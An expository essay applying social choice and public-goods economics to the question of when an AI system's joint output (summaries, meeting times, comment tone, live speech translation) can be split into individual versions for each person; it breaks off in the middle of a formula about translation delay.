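# Splitting shared AI outputs into individual versions, and where splitting fails

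## One output for several people, and the proposal to give each person a version

A joint output is something an AI system produces once and several people receive or live with, such as a reply spoken aloud in a meeting, a summary sent to a whole team or the temperature of an office. They often want different things from it. A designer can choose one version for everybody, which means weighing some people's wishes against others', or have the system give each person a version that can change without changing anyone else's. Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, have argued for individual versions, mostly with chatbots in mind. How far their argument applies to joint outputs depends on the output, and most of the tools for working this out come from the economics of public goods.

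Four colleagues meet to plan a product launch. Ana and Bruno speak Portuguese, Chloe and Dev speak English, and neither pair follows the other's language well. An AI assistant works for all four. It translates their conversation live and writes a summary after the meeting. It also edits their launch plan, which is a single file, controls the meeting room's wall screen and temperature, and chooses the launch date. The colleagues disagree about nearly all of this. Bruno wants a summary he can read in a minute, while Chloe, who has to build the product, wants every technical detail. Ana likes blunt edits and Dev likes gentle ones. Dev is cold at a temperature that Ana finds stuffy.

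### Combining what people want

Preference aggregation means combining several people's preferences into one choice. Suppose the launch could fall on a Monday, a Wednesday or a Friday. Ana ranks the days in that order, Bruno ranks them Wednesday, Friday, Monday, and Chloe ranks them Friday, Monday, Wednesday. Dev has no preference and abstains. Monday beats Wednesday by two votes to one, with Ana and Chloe in favour. Wednesday beats Friday by the same margin, with Ana and Bruno in favour, but Friday also beats Monday, with Bruno and Chloe in favour. Whichever day the assistant picks, two of the three voters prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox of voting in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) begins with it.

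Changing the voting rule does not help in general. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem covers rules that turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking without cycles. No such rule can meet all three of these conditions: it follows every unanimous preference, its ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two, and no one person's preferences always prevail.

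Arrow let his rules use only the order in which each person ranks the options. If the assistant also knew how much each colleague cared, Ana's mild liking for Monday could give way to Bruno's strong objection to it. But somebody would have to say how much of Ana's disappointment equals how much of Bruno's, and Arrow thought that comparison made no sense. John Harsanyi, an economist who did allow such comparisons, ran into a related gap. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out his theorem before criticizing its use. Assume that an AI system and the people it serves all satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility and share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers whatever they all prefer. Its utility for an outcome $x$ must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

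$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

The theorem does not specify the weights. Harsanyi argued that they should be equal, because a chooser who did not know which person they would be should give each possibility the same probability. That is a moral argument, and a team whose members hold different ranks might well reject it.

Developers of language models aggregate preferences too, often without choosing a rule on purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard training method, annotators compare pairs of answers, developers fit a "reward model" that predicts which answer people prefer, and they then train the language model to score well on it. When annotators truly disagree, fitting one reward model settles the disagreement somehow. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain how. With unlimited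 comparisons, and a reward model free to give each answer any score, the learned scores rank answers exactly as a voting rule from the eighteenth century would, the Borda count:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\left[P(y \succ y')\right]$$

Here $P(y \succ y')$ is the share of annotators who prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$, and the average runs over rival answers drawn at random.

Suppose 55 of every 100 annotators rank a short summary first, a medium one second and a long one last, while the other 45 rank the medium one first, the long one second and the short one last. The short summary beats each rival with 55% of annotators, so its score is 0.55. The medium one beats the short one with 45% and the long one with everybody, which averages to 0.725. Training therefore favours the medium summary, although a majority prefers the short one. Halpern and colleagues repeat the classic complaint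 that Borda can reward bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

### The case for a version each

One response to the problems with aggregation is to give each person their own version. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) made an early form of this proposal in *Personalisation within bounds*. They argued that people may legitimately disagree about how a model should talk and what values should guide it, so models that learn from each user separately might suit each user better, within limits that society sets. Gârbacea (2026) makes the case most directly in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. She takes Arrow's theorem as a motivation, while granting that its formal conditions do not transfer directly to RLHF, which fits continuous scores, whereas the theorem concerns rankings. But she thinks one lesson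 does transfer, that no way of combining differing preferences is neutral between values. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a model trained on the pooled data will lean towards directness, and the 40% will keep getting answers they did not want. A user whose preferences on formality, length and tone are all in the minority will be poorly served on all three.

She writes that personalization offers "a genuine Pareto improvement", a change that leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Her examples are adjusting a model's technical depth, formality and level of detail to the single user who is asking. A software engineer with a production bug and a student meeting the same concept for the first time get different explanations, and neither is worse off because of the other's answer.

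For cases like these the reasoning is sound, and it fits in a line. Let $u_i(y)$ measure how good version $y$ is for person $i$, and let $y_i^*$ be the version that person $i$ would like best. Then for any single version $y$ that a system might give to everyone,

$$u_i(y_i^*) \geq u_i(y) \quad \text{for every person } i.$$

If each person gets their favourite version, nobody does worse than with the common version, and anyone whose favourite differs from it gains. This also avoids the problem with the weights in Harsanyi's formula, because nothing is summed across people. The proposal is attractive because it replaces a question about fairness between people with the easier question of what each person likes.

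Individual versions are guaranteed to leave no one worse off only if each person gets the version that is in fact best for them, and a system has to guess which one that is. Developers rarely have enough data on one user to fit a separate model, so, as Halpern and colleagues describe, current methods place all users in a shared space of a few dimensions and locate each new user from a handful of choices. A bad guess can leave a user worse off than the common version would have. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalized models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text, but an average gain can include losses for some users, and a Pareto improvement allows none. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) also notes that the experiments conflict, with some studies reporting gains from personalization and others finding that models without it often do as well or better. The claim that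 individual versions are a Pareto improvement is therefore safest as a claim about what good enough personalization could do.

Even when each user gets an individual version, some decisions still require combining many people's preferences. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI said it invests in personalization because no single set of behaviours is likely to suit everyone. It also reported asking about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank candidate answers to sensitive prompts, so that it could revise its models' default behaviour. All users share these defaults until they change a setting. They also share the limits on personalization, which OpenAI wanted public views to help shape.

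### One output, one recipient

The engineer and the student in Gârbacea's example never see each other's answers. They disagree only in the sense that a developer who insisted on one model for both would have to choose between them, and letting the model vary removes that conflict. The argument assumes that each output has one recipient.

For a long time people mostly used chatbots one-on-one, and the software is built for that. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out that the standard conversation format has one slot each for the system's instructions, the assistant and the "user". If Ana and Dev both write to the assistant, the interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested would combine their messages in the user slot, with a name in front of each. Training follows the same pattern, since RLHF typically reduces feedback to a single reward. A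 model built this way has no explicit representation of Ana and Dev as two people with separate claims on it.

Assistants designed for one user now also involve other people. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) call the arrangement of information and authority around one primary user the "single-user assumption". They reviewed 58 studies in which it broke down, including cases of families talking with one assistant and friends planning together. Sometimes people became involved without using the assistant, as when it picked up a bystander's speech and treated it as the user's. The review shows that such cases are varied, but it is weak evidence of how common they are, because the reviewers kept only studies that documented or argued for a specific risk.

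Yang and colleagues write that an assistant with one user picks the action $a$ with the highest utility $u(a)$. When several users share its action, it has to weigh their utilities $u_1(a), u_2(a), \dots$ against one another, so it needs weights again. Tan and colleagues, who would rather see many AI systems under different agreed norms than one system serving an aggregate, similarly observe that it is fairly clear what it means to assist one person but much less clear what it means to assist several people with conflicting values.

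In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment becomes a problem of social choice, the field that Arrow founded, when a decision affects more than one person. They test their methods on people's preferences about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems and the responses of language models. The last differs from the others because a chatbot's answer usually affects one reader, and readers have to agree on it only because a developer has chosen to ship one model for all of them. A kidney can go to only one patient, however many models the developer ships. Personalization therefore removes the conflict over chatbot answers but not the conflict over kidneys. Wojtowicz and colleagues' mathematics handles both in the same way, which is appropriate for their purposes.

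Gârbacea comes close to this distinction when she asks which behaviours a developer should personalize at all. She would let style, tone and length vary because they mainly affect the user, but keep accuracy and safety the same for everybody because they affect other people. This is also her answer to the worry that personalization would erode shared standards. Her scheme sorts behaviours by the harm they might do, so it has no separate place for a launch date or a line in a shared plan, which reaches several people at once but need not harm or mislead anyone. Even with a perfect profile of Ana, Bruno, Chloe and Dev, the assistant would know only what each of them wants, and whether it can give them four different versions depends on the kind of output.

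### Goods that people share

Economists have terms for that dependence, most of which come from Paul Samuelson, who put the theory of public goods into equations in 1954. A good is non-rival if one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others. It is non-excludable if nobody in the group can be kept from receiving it. The two properties are independent, so there are four kinds of good.

| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
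|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | *Private good:* a loaf of bread; a delivery robot's next trip, booked by one customer | *Common-pool resource:* fish in the open sea; the answering time of a robot at a public information desk |
| **Non-rival** | *Club good:* a film on pay television; an AI-written market briefing behind a subscription | *Public good:* street lighting; an AI system's announcement over a station's loudspeakers |

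Shoppers with different tastes in bread can buy different loaves, but neighbours with different tastes in street lighting come into conflict because they share a lamp with a single brightness. A neighbour who wants darkness cannot opt out of the light. This is forced uniformity, in which everyone must receive the same version whatever they would prefer. The passengers in the station are in the same position, since a traveller who finds the announcement too long or too loud hears it anyway.

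Technology can change which cell of the table a good belongs in. Broadcasters made television excludable by encoding the signal, and a railway could do the same with its announcements by sending them to passengers' phones and turning the loudspeakers off. But a good can be excludable and still be the same for everyone who receives it, as when all the subscribers to a pay channel watch the same film. An output is splittable only if each person can have the version that is best for them at no loss to the others, and the table alone does not show when this is possible.

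The assistant in the meeting translates, summarizes, edits the plan, sets the screen and the temperature, and chooses the date. For which of these five jobs can it give Ana, Bruno, Chloe and Dev their own versions?

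## The conditions an output must meet to be split

In 1954 Samuelson distinguished goods by how the amounts that individuals consume relate to the total. If a bakery sells ten loaves, the loaves its customers take home add up to ten. If a street lamp gives a certain amount of light, every neighbour gets that amount. Econlib's *Which Goods Should Be Public*, a chapter by the economist James Buchanan, has the distinction in symbols. Let $X$ be the total and $x_i$ the amount that person $i$ consumes. For a private good,

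$$X = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n$$

and for a "collective consumption good", Samuelson's name for a public good,

$$X = x_1 = x_2 = \dots = x_n.$$

Samuelson then worked out how much of a collective good a society should provide. But two summaries, or two launch dates, differ in more than amount, so a model of AI outputs needs versions in place of Samuelson's quantities.

### Two conditions and what follows from them

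Let $y_i$ be the version that person $i$ receives, which could be a text, a temperature, a start time or nothing. An output for $n$ people is a list $(y_1, \dots, y_n)$. Some lists are impossible, so let $F$ be the set of feasible ones, and let $Y_i$ be the set of versions that person $i$ gets in at least one feasible list. Each person has a utility $u_i(y_1, \dots, y_n)$, which may depend on the whole list because people sometimes care what others receive.

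An output is certain to be splittable if it meets two conditions:

- *Free combination.* Any version that one person could have can go together with any version that another could have. In symbols, $F = Y_1 \times Y_2 \times \dots \times Y_n$.
- *Self-regarding preferences.* Each person cares only about their own version, so that $u_i(y_1, \dots, y_n) = u_i(y_i)$.

The proof is short. For each person, let $y_i^*$ be a version in $Y_i$ that they like at least as much as any other. Free combination makes the list of favourites $(y_1^*, \dots, y_n^*)$ feasible. Now take any other feasible list $(z_1, \dots, z_n)$. Since each $z_i$ is also in $Y_i$, and since people care only about their own version,

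$$u_i(y_i^*) \geq u_i(z_i) \quad \text{for every person } i.$$

Nobody prefers the other list, so the list of favourites is Pareto-optimal, meaning no feasible alternative would be better for someone without being worse for someone else.

The list of favourites gives everybody the best version they could have had under any arrangement, so it maximizes Harsanyi's sum for any positive weights a designer chooses. This is a stronger property than Pareto optimality, which a list can have while treating some people very badly.

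Without free combination, the guarantee fails for some preferences. Suppose each person could receive a particular version, but they could not all receive those versions at once. If those versions are their favourites, at least one person has to go without their favourite. Other groups might have no trouble with the same output. For example, a group that can have only one start time loses nothing if everyone wants to start at 11.

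### Three summaries and three start times

Bruno wants a summary of 100 words, Ana one of 300 and Chloe one of 800. Let each reader's loss be the difference between the length they get and the length they want. If the assistant writes three summaries, everyone loses 0. If it writes one summary of $y$ words, the total loss is

$$L(y) = |y - 100| + |y - 300| + |y - 800|.$$

For any length between 100 and 800 words, Bruno's and Chloe's losses add up to 700, because each added word increases Bruno's loss by one and reduces Chloe's by one. The total loss for all three is therefore lowest at 300 words, where Ana loses nothing. Bruno then gets 200 words too many and Chloe 500 too few, for a total loss of 700.

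Suppose the same three people are choosing when to hold a meeting. Bruno would like to start at 9:00, Ana at 11:00 and Chloe at 16:00. The calculation is the same, with an hour in place of every hundred words. The best single time is 11:00, which is 2 hours from Bruno's preference and 5 from Chloe's, for a total loss of 7. Giving each person their preferred time would reduce the calculated loss to 0, but each of them would then attend alone.

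Eleven o'clock is best only if the goal is the smallest total loss. To minimize the largest individual loss, the start time would be 12:30, when Bruno and Chloe each lose 3.5 hours and Ana loses 1.5. The total rises to 8.5 hours, but Chloe loses less than she would at 11:00. To choose between the two times, someone has to weigh Chloe's gain against Bruno's and Ana's losses. The summaries don't require that decision, because the same list is best under both rules and everyone loses nothing with it.

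### When one person's version limits another's

The meeting is a case of forced uniformity. Every feasible list has the form $(y, y, \dots, y)$, as in Samuelson's equation for collective goods, so the assistant cannot change the start time for Chloe without changing it for Bruno.

Free combination can also fail when people's versions differ but draw on a shared budget. If version $y_i$ costs $c_i(y_i)$ to make, the feasible lists are those with

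$$c_1(y_1) + c_2(y_2) + \dots + c_n(y_n) \leq B.$$

Suppose a colleague has to check every summary before it goes out and has time for only 900 words. The three readers' favourite summaries total 1,200 words, so 300 have to be cut. The assistant could cut all 300 from Chloe's summary, or 100 from each reader's, which would leave Bruno with no summary at all. The total loss is 300 words either way, so even the rule of minimizing the total, which settled the start time, doesn't determine who should bear the loss. The same kind of conflict arises over computation when a long analysis for one user delays the answers to others.

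The two failures need different remedies. If the colleague finds time to check 1,200 words, all three favourite summaries fit and the conflict over them is resolved. But a meeting can have only one start time, however much time or computing power is available. With a shared budget, it can also make sense to write fewer versions, because the colleague would check a common summary only once.

*Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) puts private and collective goods into a single framework. A group has to pick one alternative on each of several issues, and a person's utility is the sum of what they get from the alternatives picked. Dividing private goods is a special case in which each good is an issue with $n$ alternatives, one for each person who might receive it. The alternative "give it to Ana" has value only for Ana.

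A splittable output fits the framework too, with each person's version treated as a separate issue that matters only to that person. Conitzer and colleagues measure fairness against a "proportional share", which is one $n$th of the utility a person would have if they could decide every issue alone, where $n$ is the number of people. When an output is splittable, each person decides every issue that matters to them, so they get all of that utility. A single decision that binds everyone may make it impossible to give each person even a proportional share. In an example from the paper, Alice likes Italian food but not Indian, and Bob has the opposite preference. If they eat out together once, one of them gets everything they wanted and the other gets nothing, whereas a proportional share would be half. If they also had a film to choose, each could give way on one of the two decisions.

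Conitzer and colleagues also explain why envy, the usual test of fairness in dividing goods, is of little use for public decisions. If Bob could trade places with Alice at the Italian restaurant, he would still be eating Italian food. When everyone must have the same output, nobody can prefer someone else's version to their own, however much they dislike it. A designer who checks whether any user would rather have another user's output will therefore find no complaints, whether the output is splittable and everyone has their favourite or it is uniform and there is nothing to swap.

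### When people care what others receive

The condition that preferences be self-regarding can fail even if the system could easily produce any combination of versions. In the classic treatment, *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Amartya Sen asked whether a society could give people control over some private matters and also respect every unanimous preference. His example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. The options are that Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

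1. Prude thinks the book indecent and would like nobody to read it. If someone must, Prude would rather suffer through it than let Lewd enjoy it. Prude's ranking is: nobody, Prude, Lewd.
2. Lewd would enjoy the book, but would enjoy making Prude read it even more. Lewd's ranking is: Prude, Lewd, nobody.
3. Give Lewd the right to decide between "Lewd reads" and "nobody reads". Lewd wants to read, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads".
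4. Give Prude the right to decide between "Prude reads" and "nobody reads". Prude doesn't want to read, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads".
5. Both of them prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so a society that respects unanimous preferences must rank "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads".

The rankings form a circle, so each of the three outcomes ranks below another. Sen proved more generally that no rule can handle every possible set of preferences, follow every unanimous preference, and also give at least two people the final say over at least one pair of outcomes each.

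The philosopher Allan Gibbard later gave an example with two neighbours who paint their houses, and it applies directly to individualized views. Suppose the assistant comments on drafts that Ana and Dev have each written. Ana likes blunt comments and thinks Dev needs them too, to toughen up. Dev likes gentle comments and thinks Ana needs them too, to learn some tact. Each gets $a$ points if their own comments have the tone they like, and $b$ points if the other person's comments have that tone.

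| Ana's comments | Dev's comments | Ana's points | Dev's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | Gentle | $a$ | $a$ |
| Gentle | Blunt | $b$ | $b$ |
| Blunt | Blunt | $a + b$ | $0$ |
| Gentle | Gentle | $0$ | $a + b$ |

All four combinations are feasible, and if the assistant gives each of them the tone they like, each gets $a$. If $b$ is larger than $a$, this personalization leaves both worse off than if the assistant gave each of them the tone they dislike.

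If $b$ is smaller than $a$, the list of favourites is Pareto-optimal again, so a little interest in what other people receive need not make individual versions inefficient. But it still undermines Gârbacea's argument for them. Suppose the assistant has been giving everyone blunt comments and now switches to individual ones. Dev goes from 0 to $a$, but Ana goes from $a + b$ to $a$. She is worse off because Dev's comments have changed, even though her own have not. With any positive $b$, moving from a common version to individual versions is no longer a Pareto improvement.

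Physically separate objects can pose the same problem as a joint decision when each goes to one person but others care who that is. *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* (2021) turns each item into an issue with one alternative per possible recipient, as Conitzer and colleagues do, but in its setting, giving an item to Ana may help or hurt everyone in the group.

#### Replies to Sen

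One way out is to deny that people have a right to decide matters in which others take an interest. Hillinger and Lapham argued in 1971 that liberalism includes no general presumption in favour of free choice when a person's choice affects the welfare of others. Sen (1971), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal: Reply*, answered that such a liberalism would protect a person's freedom "only so long as nobody else objects". It would add nothing to the principle of respecting unanimous preferences, and would not address minority rights or privacy. Sen's answer is convincing for individualized views, because if Ana's opinion about Dev's comments were enough to cancel Dev's choice of tone, one colleague with opinions about everyone's comments could cancel everyone's settings.

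Gibbard replied that people may trade their rights away. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd leaves it alone, and both would prefer this deal. Ana and Dev could make a similar agreement and have the assistant carry it out. But each of them would gain by breaking it. Ana, for example, would still like her own comments to be blunt. To enforce the agreement, the assistant would have to stop her from changing the tone of comments that only she reads. People sometimes want to be held to such a bargain, but a designer should not assume this from their preferences alone.

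The designer can also limit which preferences count. Julian Blau proved in 1975 that the paradox needs "nosy" preferences, in which people care about others' choices as well as their own. If the assistant ignores what Ana wants for Dev and what Dev wants for Ana, the remaining preferences meet the condition of being self-regarding, and the proof holds. But the assistant will then sometimes turn down a change that both of them want. Sen thought that anyone who takes liberal values seriously may have to accept this, and it seems a small drawback for the tone of private comments. Limiting the preferences also makes the case for personalization more modest, because individual versions are then best for everyone only by the preferences the designer chose to count.

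The philosopher Hun Chung has proved that rights can still conflict with unanimous preferences when the theory allows people to describe and understand the same events differently. According to Mapping Ignorance, a science website, some philosophers had hoped that allowing for these differences would ease the conflict.

#### People who receive no version

Ana minds Dev's comments because of her opinion about what is good for Dev. In other cases, one person's version affects someone else, who may not receive a version at all. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) separates two senses of alignment for this reason. An AI system has *direct alignment* if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever the effect on others. It has *social alignment* if it pursues goals that take into account everyone it affects. The two differ when there are externalities, which the paper defines as effects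 on people who have not agreed to them and whom the beneficiary does not compensate.

In one example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep users engaged on a social network. It does so, but it also increases political polarization. If Mark finds out and keeps running it anyway, this is a failure of social alignment, since the system is doing what its operator wants. If Mark is dismayed, it is also a failure of direct alignment, because the goal he gave the system was narrower than what he cared about.

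Each user of such a network can have their own feed, so free combination holds. Suppose that users care only about their own feeds and that each has a single favourite. The list of favourite feeds is then Pareto-optimal, even counting the people who suffer from the polarization, because any change to a feed would make its reader worse off. But splitting was supposed to give users their favourites "at no loss to the others", and here the polarization harms other people. Deciding whether to change the feeds requires weighing readers against bystanders, and individual versions do not help with that.

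Korinek and Balwit do not think that a system must eliminate its externalities. A company that improves its product harms its competitors, and most societies accept that. Nor do they expect a society to rank every option. People may agree that option A is better than both B and C but disagree about which of B and C is better. They define an AI system as socially aligned if its choices fit the rankings people generally agree on. Where there is no general agreement, society may let operators choose, or it may need to settle the matter through politics.

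This gives a designer a way to distinguish effects that should limit personalization from opinions that should not. Sen's reply to Hillinger and Lapham shows a weakness in it. Korinek and Balwit allow near-universal agreement to stand in for unanimity, but nearly everyone in a town might agree that a neighbour should not read a certain book, and agreement alone would then count against the neighbour's choice. Korinek and Balwit also discuss rights as a way for a society to fix some entitlements and leave the rest open. A right to read what one likes would protect the neighbour, so a designer who relies on general agreement needs such rights as well.

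### Why the table of goods does not settle the matter

The outputs that nobody can personalize are not the same as public goods, which are neither rival nor excludable, although the table in the previous section may suggest that they are. Street lighting and loudspeaker announcements are both, but many other things are only one or the other.

A report on a public website is non-rival and non-excludable, yet each reader can have their own software translate it, shorten it or read it aloud without other readers noticing. Being non-rival helps, since a thousand people can start from the same page without using it up. A radio broadcast is also a standard example of a public good, and each listener can still turn the volume down or run the speech through a captioning program.

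Some outputs must also be the same for everyone who uses them, even though people can be excluded from them. The seats in a shared taxi are rival and excludable, but all the passengers travel by the same route. A driverless taxi that uses AI to choose the route cannot take one passenger along the coast and another through the hills. Forced uniformity and non-excludability are therefore different properties, and an output can have either without the other.

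The table's history helps explain why it is a poor guide here. Richard Musgrave first used the definition of public goods as non-rival and non-excludable in 1969, according to Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, though Samuelson is usually credited with it. The four-cell table followed in 1973, in a book Musgrave wrote with Peggy Musgrave. He wanted to justify the state's role in providing certain goods. Thirty years earlier, he had pointed out that when many people pay for a service they all enjoy, any one of them can pay less without noticeably reducing it, but the service shrinks if everyone does so. Excludability matters to that argument because a provider who can turn people away can make them pay. It doesn't directly affect whether two people who both receive a good can receive it in different forms.

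Economists also did not agree for long on what the terms meant. Arrow (1969), in *The Organization of Economic Activity*, complained that the literature contained no clear general definition of either public goods or externalities. The ambiguity between equal availability and equal consumption matters a great deal for splitting. In Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, Buchanan gives the orthodox definition of a public good as one that is "equally available to all members of the relevant community". People who have the same amount available can consume different amounts, but Samuelson's equation sets everyone's consumption equal.

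In *A Note on Public Goods* (1998), Christiaans discusses three constraints that distinguish these cases. The constraints use the same symbols as Samuelson's equations, except that $X$ is the amount available.

| Constraint | What one person can do without affecting the others | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + \dots + x_n \leq X$ | Take more, as long as some is left over | Words that a colleague has time to check |
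| $x_i \leq X$ for every $i$ | Take any amount up to $X$ | Pages that each person reads of a shared report |
| $x_i = X$ for every $i$ | Nothing | The light from a street lamp |

For a given $X$, the constraint $x_i \leq X$ satisfies free combination. Bruno can read two pages of the report and Chloe all forty, and neither choice limits the other. Under $x_i = X$, only one list is feasible. Both constraints describe goods that many people can use at once, but a person may take less than everybody else only under the first. Christiaans notes that some economists call a good "non-rejectable" when the equality holds.

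The same property has several names. The encyclopedia entry *public good* lists "impossibility of rejection" separately from non-excludability, with the example of national defence, which protects pacifists even if they don't want it. CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, a chapter of an economics textbook, makes the related point that a provider's ability to exclude people matters for things they want, while for "public bads" such as air pollution it matters whether people can be protected. Any version of a joint output can be a good for one person and a bad for another. Ana likes the meeting room cool and would mind being shut out of it, while Dev would like a way to escape the cold.

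Some apparent forced uniformity comes from a rule that somebody has made. A manager may insist that the whole team receive an identical summary, but could end that uniformity by changing the policy. No change of policy would let three people attend one meeting at three different times. Christiaans draws a similar line for excludability, keeping "non-excludable" for goods that by their nature leave no way of keeping anyone out. Christiaans would call a meadow on which all the neighbours may graze their cattle "non-exclusive", although textbooks often call it non-excludable. A cow that eats the grass excludes all the others from it, and only the law of common property keeps the neighbours from shutting one another out.

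Being able to refuse a version is also less useful than being able to change it. A subscriber who dislikes a film's ending can switch off the film but cannot see a different ending, so the people who choose the film still have to weigh subscribers' tastes against each other. Refusing can also mean losing something else the person wanted. Dev could leave the cold meeting room, but would miss the meeting. An output can be split when each person can change their own version to the one they like best, without changing anyone else's or giving up something else they wanted from it.

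## Translation for each listener

When Ana speaks Portuguese in the launch meeting, Bruno understands her, but Chloe and Dev need English. An interpreter who translated aloud would make all four sit through everything twice. If the assistant instead plays English through Chloe's and Dev's headphones, Bruno doesn't have to hear the translation. Ana's speech is then the shared state, the single source of everyone's audio, and what each person hears is an individualized view of it.

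### From one voice to several audio streams

Speech translation traditionally takes three steps. Speech recognition turns Ana's voice into Portuguese text, machine translation turns that text into English, and speech synthesis reads the English aloud. Zoom built its 2026 translator for video meetings this way, according to Compare the Cloud's *Zoom launches real-time spoken translation for meetings*. The software sends each participant audio in their preferred language and, by default, keeps the original voice in the background.

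A mistake in one step carries over to the next. If the recognition software mistakes "sexta" (Friday) for the similar-sounding "sesta" (a nap), even a flawless translation of the text will be wrong. The text also loses Ana's tone of voice, and each step can add delay. Gadget Hacks, citing Google's engineers, puts the delay of older three-step systems at 10 to 20 seconds.

Google has since moved to a single model that takes in speech and produces translated speech. Google's developer page *Gemini 3.5 Live translate* lists audio as the input and translated audio with a text transcript as the output. The model also preserves the speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch, according to Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, so Chloe could hear Ana's annoyance in the translated speech.

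The meeting software then has to send different audio to different people. This is easy in a video call, where everyone already receives sound on their own device. A designer can make one English stream and send it to both Chloe and Dev, or make a separate one for each. Separate streams would let each listener have a different voice, pace or vocabulary, but the two translations could also use different words for the same thing.

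### How long to wait before speaking

Portuguese usually puts adjectives after nouns, so Ana says "a reunião semanal" where an English speaker would say "the weekly meeting". Software that translates each word immediately will say "the meeting" and then have to fit in "weekly". If it waits for "semanal", it can produce a natural phrase, but it falls further behind Ana. The wait can be longer for a language such as Hindi, which usually puts the verb at the end of the sentence. Google says Gemini 3.5 Live Translate balances waiting for context with keeping up with the speaker, and stays a few seconds behind throughout.

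On 2 December 2026 Google released a successor, which Li and Crew (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*, presented as faster. Google said that the wait had fallen from over three seconds to under two, as McNeal (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*, reported. That figure covers only the wait before the translation starts. GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026) gives the full results from the evaluation report by Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory:

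| Measure | Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | Gemini 4 Live Translate |
|---|---|---|
| From the speaker's start to the first translated sound | 3.20 seconds | 1.83 seconds |
| From the end of a word to the start of its translation, on average | 4.00 seconds | 4.81 seconds |
| Translation quality, out of 1 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The new model starts translating sooner, but after that its translation of each word arrives later on average. Its translations are also better, which fits the idea that more context helps, although the test does not show that the longer lag caused the improvement. Google used 1,500 speech segments in 12 language pairs. Software counted the translation errors, so a score of 0.64 does not mean that 64% of the words were right. The test used Google's developer interface, and delays in an actual meeting may differ.

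### Google Meet and Zoom in 2026

Until October 2026, Google Meet could translate between only one pair of languages per meeting. In April, Google (2026) listed the pairs as English with Spanish, French, German, Portuguese or Italian. That was enough for Ana, Bruno, Chloe and Dev. But if Emil, a supplier who speaks only German, joined their call, setting the meeting to English and Portuguese would exclude him, and setting it to English and German would exclude Ana and Bruno. This forced uniformity came from how Google had built the product, and Google could remove it.

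On 22 October, Google (2026) replaced Meet's meeting-wide translation setting with a control for each participant. Meet now detects which of 63 languages someone is speaking and translates their speech into each listener's preferred language, with captions that match the audio. Ana can hear Emil in Portuguese while Chloe hears him in English.

Participants can also list other languages they understand, and Meet leaves those untranslated. *Facilitating Global Team Meetings Between Language-Based Subgroups* (Zhang, Asamoah Owusu and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which non-native English speakers often preferred to receive English messages in English but liked software to translate what they wrote.

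Zoom released its version in stages. Slator's *Zoom’s In-House AI Live Speech Translation Goes Live* (2026) describes an April 2026 test release for paying customers with US-based accounts, in English, Chinese, French, Japanese and Spanish. Zoom (2026) announced the launch on 22 July. Cabral's *Zoom launches live voice translation, with Arabic coming in late 2026* (2026) reports that it launched in the same five languages, with Arabic to follow late in the year. The four colleagues could not have used it at launch because it did not include Portuguese.

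Judged by the two conditions for splitting, Meet now comes close to free combination. Chloe can switch to another language, or turn translation off, without changing what Dev hears. But a listener's options depend on the speaker, because Meet lets users decide whether it translates their speech for others. If Ana refuses, Chloe cannot get Ana's words in English from Meet.

The equipment can limit the options too. People who join from a conference room through Google's meeting hardware can hear remote speakers in translation, but Meet does not translate their own speech for others. If the four colleagues shared that equipment on a call with Emil, he would hear them untranslated. As with the station announcement, everyone in the room would also hear the same language from the loudspeakers. The colleagues would do better to join separately, each with a laptop and headphones.

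Many office meetings will not yet have Gemini 4 Live Translate, the newest model. McNeal reports that it came first to Meet users with a personal Google AI subscription and that business customers will get it a little later.

### What the listeners still share

Translating a lecture for each member of the audience largely meets both conditions for splitting. Each listener can hear it in a different language, and as long as nobody needs to respond, one person's delay doesn't affect the others. In a conversation, people have to take turns, so a delay for one person holds up everyone.

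Suppose Ana asks a question that either Bruno or Chloe could answer. Bruno hears the end of it immediately, but Chloe hears it perhaps five seconds later, when Bruno may already be answering. If this happens all afternoon, the Portuguese speakers will do most of the talking, even though the translation is accurate. The group could agree that Bruno should wait, but that would slow the meeting for him and Ana. The assistant cannot solve this by giving each listener separate audio, because they all still take turns in the same conversation.

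Delays add up when the question is for Chloe alone. Let $L$ be the lag before she hears its last word, $t$ the time she takes to think, and $S$ the wait between the start of her answer and the first Portuguese sound in Ana's headphones. Ana then waits for about

$$L + t + S.$$

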